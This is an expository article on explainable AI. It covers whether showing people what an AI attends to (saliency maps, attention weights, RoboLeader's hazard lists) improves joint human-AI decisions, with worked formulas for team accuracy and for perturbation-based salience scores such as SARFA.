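# Showing people what an AI attends to in its environment, and whether it improves joint decisions

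## What is shown, to whom, and how a benefit is measured

Explainable AI is a research field that tries to help people understand how AI systems work. Part of it deals with what an AI responds to in its surroundings, such as the patch of an X-ray that led to a diagnosis, the chess pieces that led to a move, or the reported hazards that led to a choice of road. Researchers have developed methods to reconstruct what the AI responded to and displays to show it. Much of this work rests on the hope that people who see what an AI relied on will better judge when to follow or overrule it.

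In Wright (2016), *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, volunteers supervised a simulated army convoy of three vehicles on a planned road. An agent (an AI that chooses actions in an environment) named RoboLeader proposed detours. Once, it recommended a detour and listed its reasons as "Potential IED (H)", "Gunfire/Sniper (M)" and "Dense Fog (L)". An IED is an improvised bomb, and the letters mark each item's weight as high, medium or low. The bomb report was for the planned road, and the gunfire and fog reports were for the detour. The most detailed version of the message also gave each report's age, which was one hour for the bomb, four for the gunfire and six for the fog. The ages had no weight letters, and nothing on the screen indicated that RoboLeader gave older reports less weight.

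The salience of a part of the environment is how much it influences what the AI does. According to the list, the bomb report had high salience, the fog had little, and the age of the reports had none, meaning that the AI ignored their age. The choice of road was a joint decision in which RoboLeader made a recommendation and a human operator accepted or overrode it. The operator's judgment mattered because RoboLeader was wrong at two of the six decision points in each mission. A commander's text messages supplied the information needed to correct these errors, such as news that a hazard on the planned road had cleared. An operator who knows that the advice rests on the bomb report can easily check it against such news, while one who reads only "Change to convoy path recommended" has to work out how the news bears on the advice.

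### Three kinds of display

A heat map over a photograph and RoboLeader's list of hazards have different origins, though both look like records of what an AI considered.

The heat map is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the AI's input that seem to matter most to its output. A program computes it from the model using an attribution method, which scores each part of the input for its influence. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of such maps and found many visual forms, including coloured overlays, outlines, boxes and blurred surroundings. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, applied the same idea to text, highlighting the words in beer reviews that most influenced a classifier's prediction of whether the review was favourable. For most models, a saliency map is an estimate and can be wrong.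 Its faithfulness, the degree to which it shows what the AI relied on, should therefore be tested separately, before testing whether the map helps people.

A designer wrote RoboLeader's list as part of the scenario, and Wright's appendix prints the messages word for word, one for each decision point. If people decide better with such a list, the experiment shows that they can use good information about an AI's reasons, but not that any method can extract information of that quality from a trained network. Explanations by human experts, which Bansal and colleagues also tried, have a related problem, because an expert can give an excellent reason why an answer is correct even though the model may have reached it another way.

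Every operator in the convoy task had a map with icons for reported hazards, and the fog icon appeared whether or not RoboLeader took fog into account. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the US Army's report on the same work, classes the icons as information about the world and the written reasons as information about the agent. The distinction matters because the icons and the commander's messages together contained everything an operator needed to choose the right road without advice. If an interface adds facts about the world and an account of the AI at the same time, decisions may well improve, but nobody can tell which addition was responsible. Wright had this problem in the second of the two convoy experiments, which added icons for the detour and also lengthened the agent's messages. The dissertation lists the overlap among its limitations.

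### What "attends to" means

An image classifier's "attention" to a pedestrian or a tumour is the measured influence of that part of the image on its output. Researchers commonly measure this influence by perturbation, which means changing or removing part of the input and recording how the output changes. The term "attention" comes from human perception, but a classifier receives all its pixels at once and does not look away from one thing to look at another, as a person does.

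*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises a study of game-playing agents by Guo and colleagues. They compared predictions of where human players look with perturbation-based maps of what the agents responded to, which is attention only in a metaphorical sense. The agents' maps were closer to human gaze when the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards, was lower than the usual 0.99.

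The metaphor causes most trouble with transformers, the networks behind today's language models, because they contain a component whose technical name is attention. For each position *q* in a text, this component computes a weight for every position *j* that it can draw on:

A(q, j) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k)[q, j]

Q and K are tables of numbers ("queries" and "keys") that the network derives from the words, and d_k is the length of one key. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weight A(q, j) sets how much of the information at position *j* flows into position *q* at that step. The weights are easy to extract and plot as a heat map, which makes them appealing as a ready-made saliency map. But they describe the flow of information inside only one component, and the rest of the network may use much or little of that information.

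Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on a range of language tasks. The weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. Very different sets of weights could also produce the same prediction. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Serrano and Smith similarly found that removing words with high weights often changed the output little, while removing words with low weights sometimes ruined it. In systems that combine pictures and text, masking a region with high attention may also leave the prediction unchanged, according to *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025).

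Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had treated each attention weight as independent of the parameters that compute it. This is a fair criticism of the substitution test, since weights that the trained network would never produce are weak evidence about the ones it did produce. The objection gives less support to using the weights as a measure of influence. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a bonus to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the attention on them by 16 to 24%. Two small language models behaved as before, a third possibly got slightly worse, and in a fourth the gains and losses roughly cancelled. These results are limited to models with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and Dangal and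 Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only over short distances in the text, although they looked for effects on behaviour over longer ones. Despite these limits, attention weights look like one candidate measure of salience among several, and a display that uses them needs the same check for faithfulness as any other.

### Two questions for the user

An experimenter can give a person who sees a display a task about the AI or a task about the world. Müller's examples of tasks about the AI include predicting which label a classifier will choose, judging whether it will be correct, and reporting whether it relied on an incidental feature of the data, such as a caption. In a task about the world, the person tries to make the right decision, such as naming a bird species, deciding whether a bone has a fracture, or choosing a chess move. Of the 68 studies, 54% gave participants tasks about the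 AI, 40% gave them tasks about the world, and the rest gave them both.

Being able to predict an AI does not guarantee good joint decisions. An operator could learn that RoboLeader always recommends a detour when someone reports a bomb on the planned road. That operator has a good mental model of the agent, meaning an understanding good enough to predict it, but still does not know whether the bomb is there. Bansal and colleagues therefore warn against using people's ability to predict the AI as a proxy for joint performance.

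Different users need to know different things about an AI. Developers and safety evaluators want to know what a system will do, so a map that exposes its reliance on a caption is useful to them. A radiologist or a convoy operator has to make a decision about a patient or a road. For them, a saliency map is inherently limited because, as Müller explains, it shows where in the image the AI was influenced but not how the AI interpreted what was there. RoboLeader's list is more useful in this respect because it names the hazard and its weight. Most participants in the experiments are also not the intended users of such displays. Laypeople took part in at least 62% of the studies that Müller reviewed, and experts in the subject of the images took part in about 9%.

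### Measures of a better decision

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is the usual measure of benefit, though it can mislead when used alone. Müller found that 78% of the studies measured accuracy, 15% timed people, and 13% recorded how often people agreed with the AI.

The convoy task shows how. Each operator made 18 route decisions over three missions. RoboLeader's advice was right 12 times and wrong 6 times. Wright and colleagues therefore kept separate counts of wrong advice accepted (0 to 6) and right advice rejected (0 to 12). A high first count is a sign of overreliance on the AI and a high second count is a sign of underreliance. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *r* the rate at which a person accepts right advice, and *w* the rate at which the person accepts wrong advice. Where there are only two options, so that rejecting wrong advice always yields the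 right choice,

accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − w).

When *a* is two thirds, an operator who accepts half of all advice at random can expect to get 9 of the 18 decisions right, and one who accepts everything gets 12. A display that only made RoboLeader more persuasive could thus raise the score by a third without making operators any better at spotting bad advice. A display that helps people tell good advice from bad has to widen the gap between *r* and *w*, which can be seen only from the separate counts.

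Decision time is harder to interpret. Wright and colleagues measured it from the agent's alert to the operator's choice, and took unusually quick answers as a possible sign of complacency, meaning approval without much thought. They also acknowledge that people answer faster when a task becomes easier. Faster decisions are a benefit only if accuracy does not fall.

Trust ratings come from questionnaires. Operators in the convoy experiments rated twelve statements, such as "I can trust the RoboLeader system", from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, trust was highest in the conditions where operators accepted the most wrong advice. High trust is a benefit only where the AI is trustworthy, which a questionnaire cannot measure.

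### Better than what?

Any claim that a display helps contains a comparison, and four are in use.

If people with an AI and its display do better than people working alone, the advice and display together help. This test is easy to pass when the AI is good, because the advice alone may account for the whole improvement. In one study of fake hotel reviews that Bansal and colleagues cite, people identified 51% of the reviews correctly on their own and 75% with an AI and its explanations. The AI alone identified 87% correctly.

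If the team beats the AI alone, the person contributes something that the AI lacks. A team that beats both the person alone and the AI alone has achieved complementarity. Bansal and colleagues tabulated eight earlier studies and found complementarity in none of them. In most, the AI was so much more accurate than the people that a team had little chance of beating it. In Wright's convoy experiments, RoboLeader alone would have scored 12 out of 18. Wright ran no group without the agent, so the experiments have no score for people alone and cannot show complementarity.

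If people who see the AI's display make better decisions than people who get the same advice without an explanation, the display caused the improvement. The result depends heavily on how much information the comparison group gets. Bansal and colleagues showed their comparison group the AI's confidence in each answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over that, but it led people to accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

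If a real explanation helps more than a sham one, the added benefit comes from its content rather than the mere presence of something that looks like an explanation. The idea goes back to a finding in social psychology that people comply more readily with a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues applied it to software, comparing no explanation, an empty explanation and a real one in a nutrition recommender with 30 participants. For images, a sham can be a map that highlights random areas, or one that highlights whatever is visually conspicuous, computed without reference to the AI.

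Such controls should be more common, because expectation alone can improve performance. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes an experiment at Aalto University in Finland in which people recognised letters better when they believed an AI was assisting them, although there was no AI. A sham can also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that had little connection to how the AI had reached its prediction. Fewer of those people followed the AI than of those who saw no explanation.

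## Theory: when seeing the AI's salient factors should help

People who supervise an AI often know things that the AI doesn't, and seeing what it considered lets them use that knowledge. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a paper on teams of people and military robots, gives an example. A planning agent shows that it based its plan on constraints x, y and z. The operator has read an intelligence report that the agent could not access, concludes that z is unimportant, and tells the agent to replan using only x and y. Without the list of constraints, the operator might not have realised that anything was wrong with the plan.

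A factor's absence from the list can be just as useful. An operator who knows that RoboLeader ignores the age of reports can overrule it when its advice rests on an old report. In both cases, the person overrules the AI where it relied on the wrong factors and follows it otherwise.

The argument needs three premises:

- The display is faithful, so that the listed factors are the ones the AI relied on.
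- The person knows which factors matter to the decision.
- The AI's error lies in which factors it used, and not in how it used them.

If RoboLeader factored in both the bomb and the fog but weighed them badly, a list of the hazards it considered would look complete, and the operator would have no reason to object.

### What the person has to contribute

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about the second premise. It assumes that a program derives the explanation from the model alone, and that the model's prediction is the best guess it can make from its input. Under these assumptions, a person who has seen the prediction learns nothing more from the explanation about the right answer, or about whether the model is wrong, unless they bring some knowledge of the task.

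Their example is an alien who cannot read any human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the display highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, and can better predict the model's output. But the alien cannot tell whether the association is correct, so its best policy is to accept every prediction.

Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of knowledge that would help. Knowledge of relevance is knowing which inputs should count, for example that race should not enter a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. Knowledge of mechanism is knowing how an input should count. For example, someone who believes that better-educated defendants reoffend less will distrust a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant is well educated. A display of salient factors is enough to judge relevance, but to judge mechanism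 a person also needs to see at least the direction in which each factor pushed the prediction.

People can also be wrong about which factors are relevant. In research on fake hotel reviews, "Chicago" was an important word for a classifier. Chen, Feng and colleagues first use it as an example of a signal that people would rightly distrust, because a city's name seems to have no bearing on whether a review is honest. They later explain that the word is informative because paid online workers had written the fake reviews about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specific details such as the neighbourhood. A reader who rejected every prediction based on "Chicago" would therefore reject some good advice. One remedy they suggest is to display a track record next to the highlight, such as how often the model is right when "Chicago" is an important word. Readers could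 use this record even if they had no intuition about which words are relevant.

### What an ideal reasoner would gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, come to a related conclusion from decision theory. They imagine a decision-maker who sees the case and the AI's prediction, and who knows exactly how likely each outcome is given what is in view. Let R be the highest average score that this person can reach with a given set of information. Then

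R(case, prediction, explanation) = R(case, prediction).

The explanation is a function of the case and the prediction, so an ideal reasoner who has both learns nothing new from it. The proof uses Blackwell's theorem on comparing sources of information, which implies that processing a signal never makes it more informative. If an explanation helps real people, it is because they cannot extract all the information in the case and the prediction on their own.

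This fairly describes the convoy task, where the icons and the commander's messages contained everything an operator needed. RoboLeader's list could still help a busy operator by picking out the one report to compare with the latest message. The result would not hold if the AI used data that the person could not see. A display could then show the person new facts about the world, but those facts would help whether or not the AI had relied on them.

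Guo and colleagues also use their framework to estimate the most an explanation could add. This ceiling is the difference in score between the best decisions someone could make with full use of each case and the best they could make without looking at it. For a biopsy decision based on chest X-rays and other hospital data, with payoffs chosen for illustration, the ceiling was about 0.12, or a quarter of the score without looking at the case. They then asked how much of this an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone. Two common attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, provided less than examples of similar patients did. All of them fell far short of the ceiling, so a doctor would still have to find most of the useful information in the case itself.

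### The arithmetic of a two-option choice

The argument for a benefit is about overruling, so the accuracy formula from the convoy task is easier to use here with *v* in place of 1 − *w*, where *v* is the rate at which a person rejects wrong advice. With *a* (the AI's accuracy) and *r* (acceptance of right advice) as before,

team accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·v.

The figures below are invented for illustration and assume an AI that is right 80% of the time.

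| | Accepts right advice (*r*) | Rejects wrong advice (*v*) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Advice without a display | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Display that only persuades | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Display that helps tell right from wrong | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

In the second row, for instance, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76. The persuasive display raises accuracy by three points, but people still accept right advice ten points more often than wrong advice, the same gap as before. The team also remains less accurate than the AI alone.

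To beat the AI alone, the team needs a·r + (1 − a)·v > a, which rearranges to

v > (a / (1 − a)) · (1 − r).

For *a* = 0.8 this is v > 4(1 − r). The AI gives right advice four times as often as wrong advice, so a person who rejects one more percentage point of the right advice has to reject four more points of the wrong advice to make up for it. Someone who accepts 95% of the right advice must reject more than 20% of the wrong advice to improve on the AI, and someone who accepts 90% must reject more than 40%. Someone who accepts 75% or less cannot improve on the AI even by rejecting all the wrong advice. The condition gets harder to meet as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the multiplier is 19, and a person who rejects much more than 5% of the right advice cannot improve on it.

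Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate how accurate people's decisions are when they cannot tell right advice from wrong. If they accept a share *A* of both right and wrong advice from an AI with accuracy *a*, their expected accuracy is (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)·*A*. For any AI that is better than chance, this rises steadily with *A* and equals *a* only when they accept all the advice.

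A recent experiment comes close to this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict, while another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with reasons for each. People who saw the separate verdicts accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They were more accurate overall (66.9% against 61.8%), though still well below the AI's 75%. The design limited how much the separate verdicts could help, because Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not those verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore couldn't help people spot the AI's errors, although they treated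 it as if it could.

With more than two options, a person who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer. If *s* is the chance of doing so, the second term of the formula becomes (1 − a)·v·s. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 possible labels for an image and an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people recognise every error. With perfect reliance on this AI, a person who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82%, and one who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

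### Where considered factors fall in the transparency model

Designers of military interfaces have a widely used scheme for deciding what an agent should show. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report, define agent transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. They took the structure of their model from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and foresees what will happen next. The model has three matching levels of information:

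- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it considers when it plans.
- Level 3 is its projection of the future, including predicted consequences, the chance of success and any uncertainty.

The factors an agent considered belong to level 2. RoboLeader's recommendation to change the route is level 1 by itself, and the factor behind it, "Potential IED (H)", is level 2. In a display for a robotic mule that the 2018 paper describes, the robot's picture of its surroundings is level 1, while the main motive for its current action, such as saving time, is level 2. An agent can detect fog and still ignore it, so people can learn little about which factors are salient to it from a map of everything its sensors picked up.

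Each level in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but the levels of the transparency model are independent, so a designer can provide one without the others. Chen, Procci and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, which would leave out the factors the AI considered. If a simulator experiment built on the model uses a display that combines several levels, it cannot show what level 2 contributes by itself.

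In the Army report, an operator who sees more of an unreliable agent's workings should trust it less, so the report does not predict that transparency will raise trust. The aim is for operators to accept accurate advice and reject inaccurate advice, which in the terms used above means raising *r* and *v* together. The report's table of outcomes also includes operators who rightly override the agent but then choose badly themselves, which is the case *s* covers. But the model is mainly a classification of information, and whether level 2 information lets anyone spot an error still depends on the three premises.

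### Checking the answer instead of the AI

Fok and Weld think an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and they doubt that people need to understand the AI's reasoning.

They illustrate this with a maze. An AI's answer is that the maze can be solved, and its explanation is a line drawn from entrance to exit. Finding a path may take a long search, but checking one takes only as long as following the line. The person can accept the answer when the line is good and spend effort only on the remaining mazes, so the team can do well even if the AI is the weaker partner. NP-complete problems have the same asymmetry, since finding a solution seems to take exponential time but checking one is quick. However, a line that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution.

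Small changes to the task can remove the benefit. Suppose a person must decide which of three exits is nearest, and the AI draws the shortest path to the one it recommends. Fok and Weld expect no complementarity, because the person would still have to search for shorter paths to the other exits. They do expect it if the AI draws the shortest paths to all three.

What an explanation lets a person check matters more than its format. If the source is reliable, highlighted text can show where Albert Einstein was born, because the highlighted sentence contains the answer. In another example, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real and relevant, so a reader who looks only at the highlight will find it convincing, but the review ends by calling the film terrible.

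Fok and Weld support their view with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone, which is called complementarity. The team did not achieve this in 21 of the others, and in the remaining three it did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. This striking match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already public, and all five successes come from mazes or question answering, which may suit teamwork for other reasons. One of the five, a quiz-game study, is also disputed. Bansal and colleagues, a group that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among studies without complementarity because the AI outperformed top players.

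If the argument is right, it also weakens the first premise. When an AI shows a path through a maze, that is a good reason to believe a path exists, even if the AI reached its answer in some other way. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be useful for a single decision. Faithfulness still matters to someone who wants to learn when the AI tends to fail. Some decisions also allow little verification. For example, nobody can confirm today whether a defendant will reoffend next year, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

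### Saliency maps show where, but not what

Most saliency maps do badly by this standard. A bright patch on a chest X-ray looks the same whether the network responded to a nodule, the edge of a rib or a flaw in the image. To verify the diagnosis, the radiologist has to examine and interpret the area unaided. Müller connects this limit with Fok and Weld's argument and concludes that saliency maps will probably help, if at all, only in tasks with particular cognitive demands.

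Sometimes people only need to know where the AI is looking. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested attribution maps for a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. A map that highlights the snow reveals this problem, and some of the maps helped people predict the classifier. The maps did not help with a set of everyday photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong. Colin and colleagues found that the difficulty of recognising the feature behind a highlight predicted such failures better than the maps' measured faithfulness did. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) offers the broader hypothesis that attribution methods convey too little information, because people have to guess what the model detected at the highlighted place and may guess wrong.

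This limit corresponds to the third premise. A map can reveal that the AI relied on something irrelevant, such as snow, but not whether it misinterpreted what it saw when it attended to the right place.

### Can a person check a missing highlight?

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that a map does not have to prove the answer, because people can check the map itself. If a radiologist sees a fracture and the map has no highlight there, the AI's verdict of "no fracture" deserves less weight. Fok and Weld partly agree. They accept that a highlight on an artifact outside the lung should raise concern about a lung cancer diagnosis, and they cite studies in which flaws like this were obvious enough to help people outperform the AI.

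They give two reasons why this seldom works. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, and then the map contains no warning. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then a person who trusts the warning rejects a correct answer. The formula shows how good a warning has to be. Suppose again that the AI is right 80% of the time, and that a person rejects its advice exactly when the map looks odd. If maps look odd for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, the team scores 0.84. If they look odd for 15% of right answers instead, it scores 0.76, which is worse than the AI alone. These figures are also illustrative, but the rule behind them applies to any choice between two options. With this AI, the team does better than the AI alone only if odd maps are more than four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones.

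A missing highlight is also limited as a warning because the radiologist can notice it only after finding the fracture, and by then has good grounds to reject the AI's verdict without the map. The map does add a reason not to be swayed by the AI's disagreement, since the AI apparently did not take the fracture into account. That could matter to a doctor who is unsure, but much less to one who overlooked the fracture.

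Even this modest benefit depends on whether a missing highlight means that the AI ignored the feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for a class of attribution methods, any score can occur with any model behaviour close to a given input. In this class, the scores add up to the model's output relative to a baseline, and the scores for two models combined are the sums of their separate scores. A score of zero on the fracture is therefore compatible with a model that ignores it and with one that reacts sharply to small changes in it. The theorem proves only that such models exist, and trained networks may seldom behave this way. Still, the score alone cannot show whether the model ignores the fracture. Altering the fracture and checking whether the output changes would be a more direct test.

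## How an AI's salience is reconstructed

Perturbation methods alter each part of an input, such as an X-ray, and check whether the AI's output changes. They require only the ability to run the AI on altered inputs. Other methods trace an output back through the network, which usually takes less computing but requires access to the network's weights. A few methods use only recorded behaviour.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers on agents that learn from reward. The survey calls an explanation method model-agnostic if it treats the agent as a black box, and model-specific if it works only for a certain type of agent. It also separates post-hoc explanations, which researchers produce after training, from intrinsic ones, where the agent's design makes its decisions readable. Most saliency maps are post-hoc.

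### Altering the input and running the agent again

For an agent that plays a game, perturbation takes five steps:

1. Run the agent on the current state *s* and record its outputs.
2. Alter one part *f* of the state, for instance by blurring a patch of the screen or removing a chess piece. Call the altered state *s′*.
3. Run the agent on *s′* and record its outputs again.
4. Turn the difference between the two sets of outputs into a score for *f*.
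5. Restore *f* and repeat the procedure for the next part.

The saliency map colours each part by its score. Researchers choose the alteration in step 2 and the score in step 4, and both choices affect what the map highlights.

A good alteration removes information without adding any. The simplest one, a grey square over part of the image, fails this test because the square has a colour and edges of its own, to which the network may react. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a local blur instead. If *I* is the frame, *A* a blurred copy of it and *M* a mask that is strongest at one point and fades with distance, the altered frame is

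I · (1 − M) + A · M.

Blurring the part of a Pong frame that contains the ball makes the ball's position less certain. Greydanus and colleagues applied the blur at every fifth pixel in each direction, which produces 256 altered frames for an 80-by-80-pixel screen.

Blurring a patch of plain background leaves it looking the same, so the patch always gets a salience score of zero, even if the agent relies on it. For example, if an agent keeps driving because the lane ahead is empty, blurring the lane would not reveal this, but adding a car to it might.

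Memory causes a similar problem, because the agents in this study could remember earlier frames and the researchers blurred only the current one. As one Pong agent positioned its paddle for a winning shot, the map highlighted little besides the paddle. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball moves so predictably that the agent hardly needs to check it in each frame. If so, the ball scored low because its image in the current frame added little, and its path may still have influenced the agent.

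Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, used a program that finds each object on the screen by comparing it with stored pictures, then paints over the whole object in the background colour. The amount of computation depends on the number of objects, which is usually far smaller than the number of patches. But the program can score only objects it has a stored picture of.

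### Scores for the change

The scores in step 4 use different outputs of the agent. Many agents estimate a Q-value for each action, written Q(s, a), which is the expected future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. Others produce a policy (a probability for each action) and a value V(s), the expected future reward from state *s*.

Greydanus and colleagues calculate one score for the policy and another for the value:

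policy score = ½ ‖π_u(s) − π_u(s′)‖²

value score = ½ (V(s) − V(s′))²

Here π_u stands for the logits, the raw numbers that the softmax function turns into action probabilities. Logits gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. The two scores appear in different colours on the same frame.

Iyer and colleagues look only at the action that the agent chose, written â:

score = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

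This score is positive for a "good" object, whose removal lowers the expected reward, and negative for a "bad" object, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man.

Puri, Verma and colleagues argue in *Explain Your Move* (2019) that these scores highlight things that have nothing to do with the choice. In their main example, the chess program Stockfish moves a white bishop to a square where it traps Black's rook and queen. A white knight protects the bishop there, so the knight matters. The white queen has no role in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so the earlier scores highlight it. Removing one black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't change the value of the chosen move. Puri and colleagues want a score that highlights the knight but not the white queen or the pawn.

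Their method, SARFA, combines two quantities. The first, specificity, is the drop in the chosen action's relative value. Softmax converts the Q-values into shares that sum to one,

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)),

and the specificity of a part is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

The second quantity, relevance, is high when the alteration leaves the other actions in the same proportion to one another. SARFA computes the softmax again without the chosen action, which gives shares P_rem for the alternatives. It then measures how far these shares moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

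D_KL = Σ P_rem(s′, a) · ln[P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)], summed over all a ≠ â

K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

K is 1 if the shares stay the same and approaches 0 as they diverge. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low whenever either of them is low:

SARFA = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and chooses the first. Softmax converts these values to shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table shows what happens when a researcher removes each of three pieces in turn. The Greydanus scores are calculated on the assumption that the agent's logits equal its Q-values and that V is the highest Q-value.

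| Piece removed | New Q-values | Greydanus, policy | Greydanus, value | Iyer | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.62 |
| B | (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (2, 3, 0) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 |

Piece A is like the knight. Removing it lowers the chosen action's value from 2 to 0 and its share from 0.67 to 0.21, so Δp is 0.45. The other two actions keep their values, so K is 1. SARFA is 2 × 0.45 / 1.45, or about 0.62, and Iyer's score is also high.

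Piece B is like the queen. Removing it lowers the value of every action by one point, so the agent's preferences don't change and Δp is zero. Iyer's score is 1 because the chosen action lost value. Iyer's score and SARFA's disagree because B affects the agent's expected return but not its choice of action. Iyer's score would be useful to someone assessing the position, and SARFA's to someone who wants to know why the agent chose this action. The Greydanus policy score is 1.5, even though the action probabilities stay the same, because it compares logits.

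Piece C is like the pawn. Without it, the chosen action is still worth 2, so Iyer's score is zero. But the second action rises from 1 to 3, so the agent would choose that one instead. The first action's share drops to 0.26, which makes Δp 0.41. Among the alternatives, the shares move from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.95 and 0.05, so D_KL is about 0.17, K is about 0.85 and SARFA is about 0.55. C doesn't add to the chosen action's value, but it keeps the second action's value below it. The agent's choice therefore depends on C, and Iyer's zero does not mean that the agent ignores it.

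The value score is 0.5 for all three pieces. Removing A worsens the agent's prospects and removing C improves them, but the score doesn't show this difference because squaring discards the sign.

SARFA's high score for C conflicts with the method's stated aim of scoring pieces like the pawn low, but it is arguably right if salience means influence on what the agent does. The discount is small here because there are only two alternatives. K cannot fall below 0.76 in this example, however good the second action becomes. With 30 equally good alternatives, as a chess position might have, K could fall to about 0.23. With just one alternative, K is always 1, so there is no discount.

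The formula has other quirks:

- It responds only to differences between Q-values. If removing a piece gave (2, 3, 2) instead of (0, 1, 0), SARFA would again be 0.62, although in one case the alternatives got better and in the other the chosen action got worse.
- It depends on the unit of reward. If the chosen action drops from 2 to 1.5, Δp is 0.12. If the same game awards ten times as many points, the drop is from 20 to 15 and Δp is less than 0.01.
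- It compares only moves that are legal both before and after the alteration. Removing the bishop also removes the bishop's move, so the piece that moves needs a special rule.

A reader of such a map therefore has to know which score produced it, though none of this makes SARFA worse than the older scores.

### Parts that matter only together

Altering one part at a time can miss the importance of parts that back each other up. If two knights both protect the bishop, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the move depends on having at least one of them. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, deal with this by averaging a part's effect over all combinations of the other parts. The number of combinations doubles with every added part, so in practice programs sample them.

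Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a second network to produce the map. Their system, VisionMask, proposes a mask for each action, replaces everything outside the mask with background, and runs the agent on the result. Training rewards a mask if the part of the image inside it leads the agent to the same action, and if the part outside it, shown alone, leaves the agent with no preference among actions. A further term keeps the mask small, because a mask that included the whole screen would otherwise score well.

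This approach tests combinations of features directly, but it also shows the agent screens with large parts missing, which may be unlike anything it saw in training. A small mask also cannot include everything the agent would have responded to. If either knight alone is enough, the mask may include only one.

### Tracing an output back through the network

Researchers who have access to the network's weights can avoid rerunning the agent for every part of its input. The methods in the table differ in how much access and computing they need.

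| Method | Work for each decision | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | One run for every altered part | Inputs and outputs |
| Trained mask | One run of the mask network, after training it for this agent | The agent's derivatives during training, then only inputs and actions |
| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Weights |
| SmoothGrad | One forward and one backward pass for every noisy copy | Weights |
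| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and a partial backward pass | Weights of a convolutional network |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | One forward pass and one backward pass under special rules | Weights, and a rule for every type of layer |
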